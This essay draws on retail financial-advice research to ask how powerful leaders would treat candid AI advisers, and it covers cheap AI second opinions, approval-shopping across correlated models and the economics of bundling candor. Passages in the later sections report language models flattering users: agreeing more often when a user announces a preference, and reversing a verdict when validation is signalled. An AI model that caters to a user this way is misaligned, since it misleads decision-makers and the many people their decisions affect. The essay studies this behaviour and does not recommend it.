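# Retail financial advice and AI advisers to powerful people: which lessons about demand for candor carry over

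## What do financial advice markets show about demand for candor?

Demand for candor is people's willingness to seek, pay for, follow and keep an adviser who will tell them unwelcome things. Economists have measured parts of it in retail finance, where individuals take advice on investing their own savings. A brokerage can offer the same advice to thousands of randomly chosen clients and then track each client's trades. That experiment is close to impossible with heads of government, so retail finance is a sensible place to start when asking how a prime minister or a chief executive would treat a candid adviser.

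Interest in that question comes partly from the prospect of AI advisers. In *The importance of AI character*, a paper from the research organization Forethought, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) expect AI systems to advise political leaders and chief executives and to take part in almost all of the world's most important decisions. They argue that the quality of those decisions will depend partly on whether the systems push back against ill-informed or reckless ideas. They recall Churchill's refusal to negotiate with Hitler after the fall of France and Gorbachev's refusal to use force as the Soviet Union broke up, and ask the reader to imagine AI systems as such leaders' closest confidants.

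This helps only if leaders use the adviser and let it change their minds. MacAskill and Davidson acknowledge that a user who really wants to grab power by unethical means will typically ignore the pushback or instruct the system to behave differently, and that competition between AI companies may favor systems that flatter. They reply that people often come to an adviser without settled goals and would be content with many kinds of answer. They also think a user might find an AI's encouragement to reflect mildly annoying, but not annoying enough to switch products. That last claim is a guess about how customers behave, and researchers have tested similar guesses on retail investors.

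Here, a principal is the person or body an adviser serves. A retail client is a principal who takes advice on investing their own savings, and a powerful principal is one whose decisions bind many others, such as a head of government or chief executive. Candor means telling the principal what the adviser has good reason to believe, including what the principal does not want to hear. Catering means shaping advice to fit what the principal already believes or wants. When an AI model caters, through agreement, flattery or one-sided argument, this is usually called sycophancy.

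Demand for candor has four steps. First, the principal must seek advice or accept an offer of it, which economists call uptake. Second, the principal must spend time or money on it, sometimes through fees hidden in the price of a product. Third, the principal must heed the advice, which here means changing a decision because of it, not just agreeing with it. Finally, the principal must keep the adviser after the unwelcome message has sunk in and a more agreeable adviser is available. A principal can take some of these steps without the others. A chief executive may pay a great deal for a consultant's report and ignore it, or may heed a warning once and then get rid of the person who gave it.

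### An offer of free advice

For *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* (2012), Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues worked with one of the largest brokerages in Germany. In 2009 the firm offered investment advice to about 8,000 customers, picked at random from its several hundred thousand active retail customers. It wrote to each of them through their brokerage account mailbox and telephoned those who did not respond.

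The offer removed the usual reasons to distrust financial advice. According to the team's project summary, *Good Financial Advice* (2011), the advice was free for a limited period and the brokerage earned no commission from it. The recommendations came from a commercial portfolio optimizer, software that spreads money across investments to get more expected return for the risk taken, and it had no instruction to push particular products. The same researchers reported in *Forschung Frankfurt* (2011), Goethe University Frankfurt's research magazine, that the investors had trailed the market by about 6 percent a year after adjustment for risk. The optimizer would have cut the share of German stocks in the average portfolio from 52 to 31 percent and moved much of the money from individual shares into diversified funds.

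About 5 percent of the clients accepted. They were more likely than the others to be male, and they tended to be older, wealthier and more financially sophisticated and to have been with the brokerage longer. Clients with the worst past performance, who stood to gain most, were less likely to accept.

Few of the clients who accepted the advice acted on much of it. According to *Good Financial Advice*, most followed none of it, and more than a third traded against it by buying securities the adviser had not recommended and selling ones it had recommended keeping. Forschung Frankfurt reports slightly more action. About half of the advised clients carried out some part of the recommendations, but on average they carried out less than a fifth, and no client carried out all of them. About 400 of the 8,000 clients accepted the advice, so even by this higher figure, perhaps 200 did anything the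 adviser suggested. Portfolios improved for those who followed the advice, and the team calculated that the clients who accepted it and then ignored it would have gained even more.

The 95 percent who declined the offer may show less distaste for candor than that figure suggests, at least at this first step. They had not yet heard what the adviser would tell them, so they cannot have been rejecting its content. The firm was an online broker that had never offered advice before, and its clients had presumably chosen it knowing that. Many may also have had an adviser elsewhere, since the researchers cite a survey in which more than 80 percent of German retail investors said they consult one. The 5 percent figure measures uptake of an unsolicited offer from a firm with no reputation for advice. It is still low for something free and useful, which is a reason to doubt that people will use good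 advice as soon as it exists.

The clients' failure to follow the advice is more relevant to demand for candor, because by then they had seen the verdict on their portfolios. The verdict was harsh, since on average the recommendations required them to replace 75 percent of what they held. The researchers allow that the list may have been too long or cumbersome to carry out. But these same investors had been turning over 70 percent of their portfolios every year before the experiment, so the work of trading alone cannot have deterred them much. The trades against the advice are also less defiant than they sound, because an investor who keeps trading out of habit will sometimes sell a share that the adviser wanted to keep. The researchers also suggest that the advice may have resembled what clients could already read elsewhere, or that clients may not have trusted it enough, and they do not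 choose between these explanations.

### What advisers tell paying clients

The German clients had an adviser with nothing to sell, but most retail clients get advice from someone who earns money when they buy a product. In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) examined how such advisers respond to a client's mistakes. They used an audit, in which trained people pose as customers and record how the seller treats them.

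The design relies on the difference between index funds and actively managed funds. An index fund tracks all or part of a market and charges low fees. An actively managed fund charges more to pay managers who try to beat the market. In *Demand-side and Supply-side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice*, Reuter and Schoar (2024) regard the benefits of spreading risk and keeping fees low as well understood. Both are reasons to choose index funds, but advisers usually earn more from actively managed funds.

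Each auditor presented one of four portfolios. The first was invested to chase returns, with 30 percent of the money in sectors that had recently done well, and the auditor asked about putting more there. An adviser can profit from this mistake because it generates purchases. The second had 30 percent in shares of the company where the auditor claimed to work. This is also a mistake, since the client could lose both job and savings in one bad year, but the adviser earns nothing from it. The third was an efficient portfolio of index funds, which needed no correction. The fourth, a control, held only cash and certificates of deposit, and the auditor asked for general advice.

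In *Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs*, presented at an MIT alumni reunion, Schoar (2025) reported figures from 456 such visits in Boston and New York. Advisers recommended index funds in 10 percent of visits and actively managed funds in 50 percent. They suggested a change of strategy in 67 percent and encouraged the client to do more of the same in 13 percent.

The advisers contradicted their clients most of the time, but they contradicted some clients more than others. Clients who held the sensible index portfolio were about 28 percentage points less likely than the returns-chasers to be encouraged, and about 40 points more likely to be told to move away from their current strategy. Advisers also encouraged holding company stock about 17 points less often than returns-chasing, although the difference in how often they discouraged the two was small enough to be chance. These patterns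 were stronger among brokers than among advisers with a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the client's interest first. Mullainathan and colleagues concluded that advisers fail to correct their clients' biases and often reinforce the ones that serve the adviser.

An adviser who contradicts a client may therefore seem candid while trying to sell them something. This makes it harder to judge an adviser's candor, human or AI, by how often the adviser disagrees.

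Clients fail to move their money to better advisers partly for reasons that lie with the clients themselves. Reuter and Schoar point out that if customers cannot tell good advice from bad, an adviser who spends more to give good advice may get no reward for it. The problem is worse in retirement saving, where results take decades to arrive. A related confusion affects paying, the second step of demand, because some clients do not realize that advice cannot be free. An adviser who states a price openly then looks expensive beside a rival who hides the charge inside the product, and may have to start hiding it too. Reuter and Schoar warn that a regulator who banned hidden fees in such a market could reduce both the supply of advice and the demand for it.

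Knowledge also affects what kind of help people look for. Reuter and Schoar cite Italian survey data in which people with more financial literacy more often wanted advice they could carry out themselves, while those with less preferred to delegate the whole decision. An adviser needs to persuade only the clients who keep the decision.

### Advice that contradicts the listener

Neither the brokerage nor the audit let researchers randomly vary whether advice agreed with what the listener already believed. This would be hard to do in ordinary practice, because advisers are often reluctant to challenge a client. When a client accepts advice, it may therefore have convinced them or only repeated what they already thought. Schoar and Sun (2025), in a paper also titled *Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs*, addressed this problem with a laboratory experiment, which they ran at MIT and Harvard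 in 2012 on about 500 people from the Boston area.

Participants first ranked seven ingredients of an investment strategy by importance. The researchers used four of these to compute a score between −4 and +4. Diversification and minimizing fees each added a point if ranked in the top three and subtracted one if ranked in the bottom three. Picking good stocks and timing the market were scored in reverse. The researchers classed anyone with a score above zero as pro-passive, meaning inclined toward index funds, and everyone else as pro-active, meaning inclined toward stock-picking and active managers. Eight test questions measured financial literacy.

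Each participant then watched one of two randomly assigned videos, in which an actor playing a financial adviser spoke for four to six minutes. One video recommended cheap, diversified index funds, and the other recommended funds run by managers with a strong record. The researchers had consulted working advisers on the scripts, and both scripts used real figures selectively, as advisers do. For example, the script recommending managed funds included the fact that all of the 20 best-performing funds over a 20-year period were actively managed, but left out how the rest had done. Participants fell into four groups, depending on their prior belief and which video they watched. The adviser agreed with what participants already believed in two groups and contradicted it in the other two.

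Participants liked advice less when it contradicted their views. Asked how far they agreed with the recommendation on a nine-point scale, they rated contradictory advice 0.64 points lower than advice that matched their views, a little over a third of a standard deviation. The difference is real but modest, given an average rating of 6.4. Participants also rated the index-fund advice 0.64 points higher on average than the active advice, but that gap came from those who already favored passive investing. They rated the index-fund video about 1.3 points higher, while those who favored active investing rated the two videos about the same.

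The participants' beliefs still moved toward the advice they heard. When they ranked the seven ingredients again, pro-active people who had watched the index-fund video had shifted 3.1 points toward index funds, compared with pro-active people who had watched the active video. Pro-passive people who had watched the active video shifted less, moving 1.6 points toward active management relative to that same comparison group, or about 2.1 points relative to pro-passive people who had watched the index-fund video. These are large shifts for five minutes of video on a scale only eight points long. Advice that agreed with the listener also had an effect. Pro-passive people became about half a point more pro-passive after hearing their own opinion from an adviser, so the two camps ended up further apart when each heard advice it already agreed with.

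The new beliefs also affected a choice with money at stake. Participants picked one of six portfolios, knowing that a lottery winner would receive $3,000 in the portfolio they had chosen. Each index fund was paired with an active fund of similar risk and return after fees. The video people watched affected their choice more than their initial beliefs did. Among people who initially favored active investing, 25 percent chose an index fund after the active video and 81 percent after the index-fund video. Among those who initially favored passive investing, the shares were 49 and 94 percent.

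The dislike of contradiction in these averages came almost entirely from financially literate people, those who answered at least six of the eight test questions correctly. They rated contradictory advice 1.2 points lower, compared with a statistically negligible 0.2 points among the rest. Schoar and Sun also measured overconfidence, meaning how far people rated their own financial knowledge above what their test score justified. Among the literate, each standard deviation of overconfidence increased the penalty by about half a point. Overconfident literate people who were pro-active also changed their views less after the index-fund video.

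| Group that heard contradictory advice | Average shift, literacy score 6–8 | Average shift, literacy score 0–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-active, watched index-fund video | 2.8 points toward index funds | 3.3 points toward index funds |
| Pro-passive, watched active video | 0.85 points toward active funds | 2.3 points toward active funds |

These figures from Schoar and Sun show that the better argument persuaded financially literate people, while the worse one mostly did not. Both arguments persuaded less literate people. A candid adviser will therefore find a less knowledgeable client easy to persuade, but so will the next adviser, who may be a salesman. Knowledge protects clients against bad advice, but knowledgeable clients also judge anyone who disagrees with them more harshly. Institutional investors such as pension funds combine expertise with high stakes, so they are a better guide to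 how this trade-off works out for powerful principals.

The laboratory and brokerage results seem to conflict. In Boston, contradictory advice changed people's minds and their choices. In Germany, most clients would not listen, and most of those who did carried on as before. Differences between the settings could explain this. The Boston participants had come to a university to hear advice and could not skip the video. They could change their minds without dismantling a portfolio or disowning past decisions, and the researchers measured the effect within minutes. The German investors had months in which to forget the advice, put off acting on it or reconsider. Schoar and Sun observe that field studies cannot tell whether people distrust the advice, fail to change their beliefs, or change their beliefs and fail to act. The Boston results make it less likely that people fail to change their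 beliefs. They do not settle the question, however, because different people took part in the two studies and over 80 percent of the Boston sample had college degrees.

### Whether clients go back

Keeping the adviser is the fourth step, and there is less evidence on it. Schoar reported that 70 percent of the auditors in the audit said they would return to the adviser with their own money. The auditors were trained, and in nine out of ten meetings the adviser had failed to recommend an index fund. An adviser who relied on such reactions to compete for clients would have no reason to change.

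The Boston participants answered a similar question about whether they would return to the adviser in the video. Those whose views had been contradicted were slightly less inclined to return, by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a nine-point scale, but differences of that size could easily be chance. Contradiction also had no detectable effect on how likable they found the adviser. These results are mildly encouraging for candid advisers, since people seem able to dislike what an adviser says without liking the adviser any less.

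Pro-passive participants gave high ratings to the correct advice, which was to buy index funds, but were no more willing to return to the adviser who gave it. Schoar and Sun infer that recommending index funds is unlikely to be profitable for advisers. The exception was financially literate participants, who were less willing to return to the adviser who pushed active funds, by about 0.7 points. All of these results are stated intentions after a single short video, so they can't show whether a client would stay with a candid adviser through several years of unwelcome meetings.

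### How the adviser earns money

If clients cannot judge advice by its content, they can still ask what the adviser gains from giving it. Schoar and Sun tested this in the same experiment by varying how the adviser described their pay. In some videos, the adviser said that the firm charged a flat fee and that their recommendations would not affect their income. In others, the adviser disclosed a commission on the funds they sold. A third version did not mention pay. The client's cost in both disclosures was $300 on a $10,000 investment, so any difference in response came from the incentive rather than the price.

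Participants rated the flat-fee adviser's recommendation about half a point higher than the commission adviser's. Their beliefs moved about 1.65 points toward the advice when the adviser took a flat fee and about 0.94 points when the adviser disclosed a commission, roughly two-fifths less. The gap was largest among the least financially literate, whose beliefs shifted 0.94 points more for the flat-fee adviser. Among the financially literate, it was about half as large and could have been due to chance. Schoar and Sun suggest that people who know they cannot assess an argument put more weight on the motives of the person making it.

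This is sensible behavior, but clients put more trust in advisers who had no sale to make whether or not the advice was good. The estimate pools both videos, so it includes flat-fee advisers who recommended the more expensive strategy.

### Sincere advisers who are wrong

Evidence from Canada suggests that bad financial advice often comes from advisers who believe it. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) compared the portfolios of Canadian advisers with those of their clients. Like their clients, the advisers traded often, chased past returns, favored expensive active funds and diversified too little. Since they bought expensive funds with their own savings, commissions were probably not their only reason for recommending them. Their net returns were about as poor as their clients', at −3 percent a year.

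The advisers seem to have held these funds because they believed in them, not to impress clients. Clients could not see their advisers' portfolios, and the advisers went on investing in the same way after they left the industry. An early draft of the research, *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), used records from three firms covering 5,920 advisers and more than half a million clients. Differences in advisers' pay accounted for 0.4 percent of the variation in how much clients chased returns. Adding the advisers' own habit of chasing returns raised the share explained to 11.2 percent. Most of the variation remained unexplained, but advisers' beliefs clearly mattered more than their pay.

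Some advice was still self-interested. The draft also describes certain funds that charge clients for selling within the first few years. Once the charge lapsed, advisers tended to move clients into a new fund of nearly the same style, which earned the adviser a fresh commission or a higher recurring one and did nothing for the client. The three economists still doubted that switching from commissions to fees would improve advice much, because most of the bad advice was sincere.

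An adviser may tell a client exactly what they think, invest their own money the same way, and still lose the client 3 percent a year. Candor as defined above requires good reason for a belief as well as sincerity, but even a well-grounded belief can be false. Changing how advisers earn money can remove a motive to mislead, but it doesn't give them knowledge they lack, and a client who has learned to trust flat-fee advisers has no defense against one who is honestly mistaken. Some of the advisers in the audit who steered auditors out of index funds may have thought they were helping.

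### Six findings to test on powerful principals

The retail research supports six findings. Several rest on a single study, so they are hypotheses about powerful principals and nothing firmer.

1. People mostly decline free candid advice.
2. Those who accept it mostly do not follow it.
3. People rate advice lower when it contradicts them, but it still moves their beliefs.
4. Advisers correct a client's errors mainly when the correction pays the adviser.
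5. A client's satisfaction is a poor guide to the quality of the advice.
6. People trust advice more when the adviser's pay does not depend on a sale.

A head of government or chief executive with an AI adviser differs from a retail client in expertise, stakes and power, including the power to instruct or replace the adviser. The advice also differs in price, in bundling (whether it is sold with other things at one price), and in how hard its outcomes are to check. Who pays differs too, since the payer may be neither the person advised nor the people who live with the decision.

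## Does nearly free advice get used more?

Most of the German brokerage clients turned down free advice, and Bhattacharya and colleagues concluded that access to unbiased advice is necessary but not enough. Cheap AI models should attract people who avoid candid advice because of its cost, but a lower price alone would not win over clients who refused it when it was free.

Advice has drawbacks besides its price. Arranging a meeting, explaining the problem and digesting the answer take time. Asking can be embarrassing because it shows another person what the client does not know or has done badly. Hearing that one is wrong is uncomfortable even when nobody else is in the room. AI reduces some of these drawbacks much more than others.

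### The money price

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or roughly 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75 percent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for $0.0004 a question.

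Human advisers often charge a percentage of the client's savings, typically 1 percent a year according to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026). On savings of $100,000, that is $1,000 a year, which would buy 2.5 million of those exam answers. Real advice takes more computing than a multiple-choice question, but a consultation costing a thousand times as much would still be only 40 cents.

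Other measures show a slower fall. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds a price index from the list prices of AI models, adjusted for their capability. On this index, the price per token (a short chunk of text) fell by about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with no fall during 2026. Epoch AI follows the cheapest model that can do a fixed job, whereas Zhu averages across the market. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task fell, but the task data covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Epoch AI's figures. The difference hardly matters to someone who wants an opinion on a plan, because the bill is tiny on either measure.

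Cheaper advice can be worse. In the King's research, 190 professional advisers and nine language models each chose among seven portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Over 20 years, the average human recommendation turned £100,000 into an estimated £230,700, compared with £189,100 for the most cautious AI setup. A 1 percent annual fee reduced the human figure to £190,300, removing almost all of the advantage.

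Little evidence so far suggests that falling prices have made investors keener on AI advice. InvestmentNews' *The advisory industry may be all-in on AI, but client skepticism lingers* (2026) reports that the research firm Cerulli Associates found 38 percent of affluent investors were at least somewhat comfortable with AI, compared with 39 percent in 2024. People do use tools that make them uneasy, so these comfort levels are weak evidence about use.

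### Time, embarrassment and contradiction

An AI model is available at any hour without an appointment, and no other person has to hear the question. These advantages can matter in medicine, where a patient who asks a chatbot avoids most of the drawbacks of getting a second opinion from another doctor. The American Medical Association's *Second opinions are a good idea—but there are caveats* lists more appointments, emotional strain and tension with the first doctor among those drawbacks. *Will My Doctor Be Offended by a Second Opinion?* (2026), from Cedars-Sinai, a hospital that offers second opinions remotely, describes the doctor's possible reaction as one of patients' biggest concerns.

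Some of the time spent on nearly free advice is now someone else's. In National Magazine's *When the robot does the research*, a Canadian lawyer writes that AI has made second opinions "instant and almost free" for clients. The lawyer received long AI-written messages from one client and struggled to explain why they were unhelpful, because going through them all would probably have wasted time.

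AI does less to make advice easier to act on once the client has it. The client still has to judge the advice, give up a belief and carry out the change. Criticism may sting less from a machine than from someone in person, but the client still has to admit a mistake. Most of the German clients who accepted advice failed at this stage. Cheaper advice should therefore increase how often people get advice more than how often they follow it, and a count of how many people consult an AI model would overstate how many decisions it changes.

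### Principals who already have staff

Money was never the main constraint on advice for a head of government or the chief executive of a large company. They have officials, lawyers and economists on salary, and the state or the company pays for consultants. Even an expensive report costs little compared with what is at stake in the decision. Cheap AI may give expertise to a mayor with three staff or the head of a small firm, but a prime minister who lacks candid advice usually lacks it for reasons other than cost.

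Cheap AI advice lets such people get more second opinions, sooner and in private. Suppose a chief executive is thinking of closing a division. Asking a person for a second opinion means revealing the plan to someone who may leak it or warn the division's managers, and a serious answer may take a week. An AI model can produce ten critiques before the next meeting. The chief executive can also ask it a basic accounting question that would be embarrassing to put to the finance director.

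This privacy is limited, because the developer or the office's technical staff may keep a record. A Delaware court quoted a chief executive's ChatGPT exchanges in a ruling against his company, the South Korean game publisher Krafton. Privacy also makes bad news easier to suppress. A minister can close the chat after a warning from an AI model, whereas an official who had given the same warning in writing would know about it and could raise it again.

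### How human advisers react

Consulting AI can also damage the advice a principal already gets. Gerri Spassova of Monash University and Mauricio Palmeira of the University of South Florida ran four experiments, each with roughly 180 to 300 participants. *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships* (Setionago, 2026) describes them for the news site PsyPost. People with advisory experience took part in the first experiment, and other adults imagined themselves as advisers in the rest. Each participant read that a client had received their advice and then consulted either an AI system or another human.

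Participants were less motivated to keep working with the client who had used AI, and they rated that client as less competent and less warm. This happened even when the client had used AI only for background information. The researchers attribute this to advisers considering AI far inferior to themselves and finding the comparison insulting. Palmeira and Spassova had argued earlier, in *Consulting multiple advisors*, that advisers are generally unconcerned when clients consult other people, at least under certain conditions.

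The clients were imagined, and a long working relationship may soften the reaction. A minister's officials also cannot drop the minister the way a travel agent can drop a customer, but they can put in less effort, and candor takes effort. An official who suspects that the minister will run every memo through a chatbot may stop volunteering unwelcome points.

In Monash University's *Revealed*, Spassova advises clients, for now, not to tell their advisers that they have consulted AI. This may be sensible for someone booking a holiday, but it has a serious drawback for a powerful person, because officials cannot correct an AI model's mistake if they do not know its answer influenced the decision.

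The second opinion can also change how much the principal trusts the first adviser. In *When AI Disagrees*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 135 people do a mental health consultation with a chatbot that played a human doctor, then showed them an AI system's second opinion. The title of Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* describes the risk. If the AI model is wrong, a candid human adviser may lose credibility despite being right.

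### Whether a second opinion improves the decision

More opinions help people in some experiments, within limits. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people in Japan to make 50 predictions each about strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed daters would want to meet again. Participants guessed, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and then gave a final answer. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70 percent of the time, and a language model wrote their explanations.

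Participants gave better final answers with three advisers than with one in the income and dating tasks, with accuracy in the income task rising from about 71 to 74 percent. Five advisers gave no further benefit. Agreement among the advisers mattered more than their number. When all three agreed, participants abandoned their own view much more often, even when that view was right.

| Task | Kept a correct first answer when all three AI advisers were wrong | Kept a correct first answer when two of the three were wrong |
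|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

In these figures from Tsuchiya and Baba, one dissenting adviser was enough to help many people keep a correct judgment. But the participants were ordinary people with no stake in their first guess. A chief executive who has announced a plan may stick to it without any adviser's support.

Choosing to ask for advice may also affect how people use it. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports an online experiment in which 336 people judged the sentiment of texts with an AI model's recommendation and could request a second opinion. Those who requested one relied less on the model when it was wrong, without distrusting it too much when it was right. This held only where the second opinions agreed with the model fairly often. People who ask for second opinions may also be more careful to begin with.

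### Asking until an answer agrees

Cheap advice also makes it cheap to keep asking until someone says yes. Suppose a plan is bad, and each adviser has a 0.1 probability of endorsing it. If ten advisers judge independently, the probability that all ten reject it is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.35. The probability of at least one endorsement is therefore

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65.

A principal who consults one adviser has a 10 percent chance of hearing that the bad plan is good, while one who is willing to consult ten has a 65 percent chance of hearing it from at least one of them. With human experts this search could take months and start rumors, but with AI models it takes an afternoon.

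Searching for an adviser who agrees also makes the endorsement weaker evidence that the plan is good. Suppose that half of a leader's plans are good, and that each adviser endorses a good plan with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.1. If the leader consults one adviser and gets a yes, the plan is good with probability 0.9. If the leader asks up to ten independent advisers and stops at the first yes, that probability falls to about 0.61, because at least one of the ten would endorse nearly every good plan and 65 percent of bad ones. Colleagues who hear only about the yes can't tell which procedure the leader followed.

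All this assumes independence. If the ten advisers always give the same answer, asking ten times is the same as asking once, and the figure stays at 10 percent. AI models fall somewhere in between. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers' model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli measured the average correlation between the models' errors, φ, and used a standard formula for the number of independent votes that k models are worth:

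effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With a correlation (φ) of 0.391, the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Ten models with the same correlation would be equivalent to barely more, and 2.2 independent advisers would have about a 21 percent chance of endorsing the bad plan at least once. This estimate is rough because the formula concerns averages, while a principal shopping for approval needs only one yes. The beta-binomial, a common statistical model for correlated yes-or-no answers, gives about 31 percent. Under either estimate, the similarity of AI models offers some protection against this kind of shopping.

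Because the models are so similar, agreement between them is less reassuring. If ten independent advisers each had a 10 percent chance of endorsing a bad plan, all ten would endorse it once in ten billion times. If they always answered alike, all ten would endorse it one time in ten, and the leader could then claim unanimous support. When Kohli's nine models all agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges who all agreed would almost always have been right.

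Newer models may not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a small test with hard science questions in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic confidently gave some of the same wrong answers. A principal who gets the same answer from several developers' models has less evidence that it is right than the agreement suggests.

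### One model, several wordings

A principal can shop for approval with a single model, because rewording the question can change its answer. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions, from naming a cat to choosing between job offers. Both options were always defensible, and the models had to reply yes or no. On average, the models agreed 29 percent of the time when the prompt named both options and ended in "right?", and 75 percent of the time when the user wrote that they should go with an option and added "maybe?". Part of the gap arises because an option can be good enough without being the better one, but a principal who wants a yes is unlikely to care about that distinction.

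Many recent models resisted the leading "right?" in some wordings but still agreed more often when the user announced a preference. Adding "I've settled on" an option before asking whether it was better raised agreement by 24 points on average, and in 105 of the 106 models. Decisive people often write like this, so a leader may push a model toward agreement without meaning to. Some wordings can reverse a verdict. In one example from *SyPS* (2026), a model judged a user to be in the wrong, then cleared them when the prompt signaled that they wanted validation.

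*Advising or Convincing?* (2026) tested six models on questions with no correct answer, such as which of two technologies a small software team should use. Each model chose a side and then responded to a user who leaned the other way. One model made a strong case for the user's side when asked for an argument, but argued for its own side when asked for help in deciding. All six models moved toward their own opinions when asked for advice, by widely differing amounts. A request for help in deciding therefore brings more disagreement, although some of that disagreement is only the model's preference.

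### Looking for the strongest objection

By contrast, a principal who is looking for flaws in a plan gains from asking more advisers, provided they think differently. Suppose only one adviser in ten would notice a particular flaw. A principal who asks one adviser has a 10 percent chance of finding it, while one who asks ten independent advisers and reads every answer has about a 65 percent chance. If the ten advisers all think alike, the chance stays at 10 percent. It is therefore worth paying for a few human outsiders as well as several AI models.

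Following the majority would lose most of that gain. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models in which at least one model chose the correct answer on 98.4 percent of questions. The majority was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. Some of the lone correct answers may have been lucky guesses, but a principal who followed the majority would also have rejected those that weren't.

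The principal must judge each objection by its reasons, because even a sound plan can attract mistaken ones. If each of ten independent advisers has a 10 percent chance of raising a mistaken objection, the principal will hear at least one 65 percent of the time. A leader who already dislikes a proposal can also search for objections to justify rejecting it.

Asking many advisers does no harm if the leader keeps all the answers, since one endorsement and nine rejections are good evidence against a plan. The leader's office could decide in advance how many models to ask and how to word the question, leave the leader's preference out of the prompt, and give every answer to someone who is free to argue with the leader. Ten answers would cost almost nothing at current prices, and the main burden would be the time needed to read them.

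## Can developers supply candor that users would not buy?

The German brokerage clients got advice only if they accepted a separate offer, and 95 percent of them did not. Users of a candid AI model might never face that choice. People use the same chatbot to draft letters, write code, summarize reports and ask for advice, usually under one subscription. If the developer, which trains the model and sets its default behavior, makes it point out flaws in a plan, people who came for help with letters and code will get the criticism too.

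### Why sellers bundle

In the 1960s the economist George Stigler explained one reason to bundle products at a single price, using the example of distributors that sold films to television stations in blocks. Kobayashi (2005), in *Does Economics Provide a Reliable Guide to Regulating Commodity Bundling by Firms?*, illustrates the argument with numbers. One station would pay 55 for the first film and 45 for the second, and the other would pay 40 and 60. To sell both films separately to both stations, the distributor can charge at most 40 and 45, which brings in 170. But each station would pay 100 for the pair, so a block priced at 100 brings in 200. The block earns more because the stations value each film differently but place the same value on the pair.

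*Commodity Bundling and the Burden of Monopoly* (Adams and Yellen, 1976) extended this to goods that cost something to produce, and to mixed bundling, in which the seller offers both the package and the separate goods. Kobayashi works through an example with four buyers. Two are like the stations above, and the other two each value one good at 90 and the other at 10. The goods cost 30 and 20 to make. The seller earns a profit of 140 from separate sales, 200 from the package alone and 230 from mixed bundling. Selling only the package is wasteful because two of the buyers each receive a good that they value at 10 but that costs 20 or 30 to make.

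Criticism from an AI model adds almost nothing to the developer's costs, so this kind of waste mostly disappears. *Bundling Information Goods* (Bakos and Brynjolfsson, 1999) analyzes large bundles of goods for which one more copy costs nothing to supply. Suppose each buyer's value for each good is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and is unrelated to their value for the others. A seller with a single good does best at a price of 0.50. Half of the buyers pay, so the seller earns an average of 0.25 per person. In a bundle of 20 such goods, each buyer's high and low values largely cancel out, and most people value the whole at close to 10. A price a little above 8 then attracts more than nine in ten buyers and earns about 0.38 per good per person. As the bundle grows, nearly everyone buys it and the seller captures nearly all of its value.

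The proof relies on free disposal, the assumption that adding a good never lowers what a buyer would pay for the bundle. Cable television roughly satisfies it, since subscribers can ignore a channel they dislike. Bakos and Brynjolfsson warn that the gains can vanish if some buyers put a negative value on part of the bundle, such as pornography or advertisements. Candor could be another example, because a chatbot's criticism comes inside the answer the user asked for and is harder to ignore than an unwanted channel.

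Kobayashi reports that economists have left most of these models' assumptions untested, and even the film example may be wrong. The economists Kenney and Klein found that distributors broke up their blocks of films more often in towns with only one station, where Stigler's theory predicts more bundling. In Kobayashi's view, most bundling happens because it is cheaper to make or sell things together. That probably describes AI models too, since a developer trains one model and its manner comes with it. The theory is still useful for working out who would end up with candor and what supplying it would cost the developer.

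### An invented example

Suppose an AI model has two users, and that each would pay the following amounts, in dollars a month.

| User | Candor | Other functions | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| B | 10 | 12 | 22 |

If the developer sells candor separately, the best price is 10. Only B buys at that price, but lowering it to 2 to attract both users would bring in just 4. The best price for the other functions is 12, which both users pay, so total revenue is 34. If the developer instead bundles candor with the other functions at 22, both users buy the bundle and revenue is 44. User A then receives candor that A would not have bought at 10.

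User A, however, is worse off. Under separate sales, A paid 12 for functions worth 20, a gain of 8, whereas the bundle's price is the most A is willing to pay and leaves A no gain. The developer receives 10 more, of which 8 is the gain A used to keep and 2 is the new value A gets from candor.

Now suppose that A dislikes candor and would pay 3 to avoid it. The compulsory bundle is worth 17 to A and 22 to B. The developer's best price is 17, which earns 34, no more than separate sales. If the developer adds a free off-switch, A turns candor off and will pay 20, so the developer can sell to both users at 20 and earn 40.

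| How the developer sells | Revenue if A values candor at 2 | Revenue if A values candor at −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Candor and other functions separately | 34 | 34 |
| Compulsory bundle | 44 | 34 |
| Bundle with a free off-switch | 44 | 40 |

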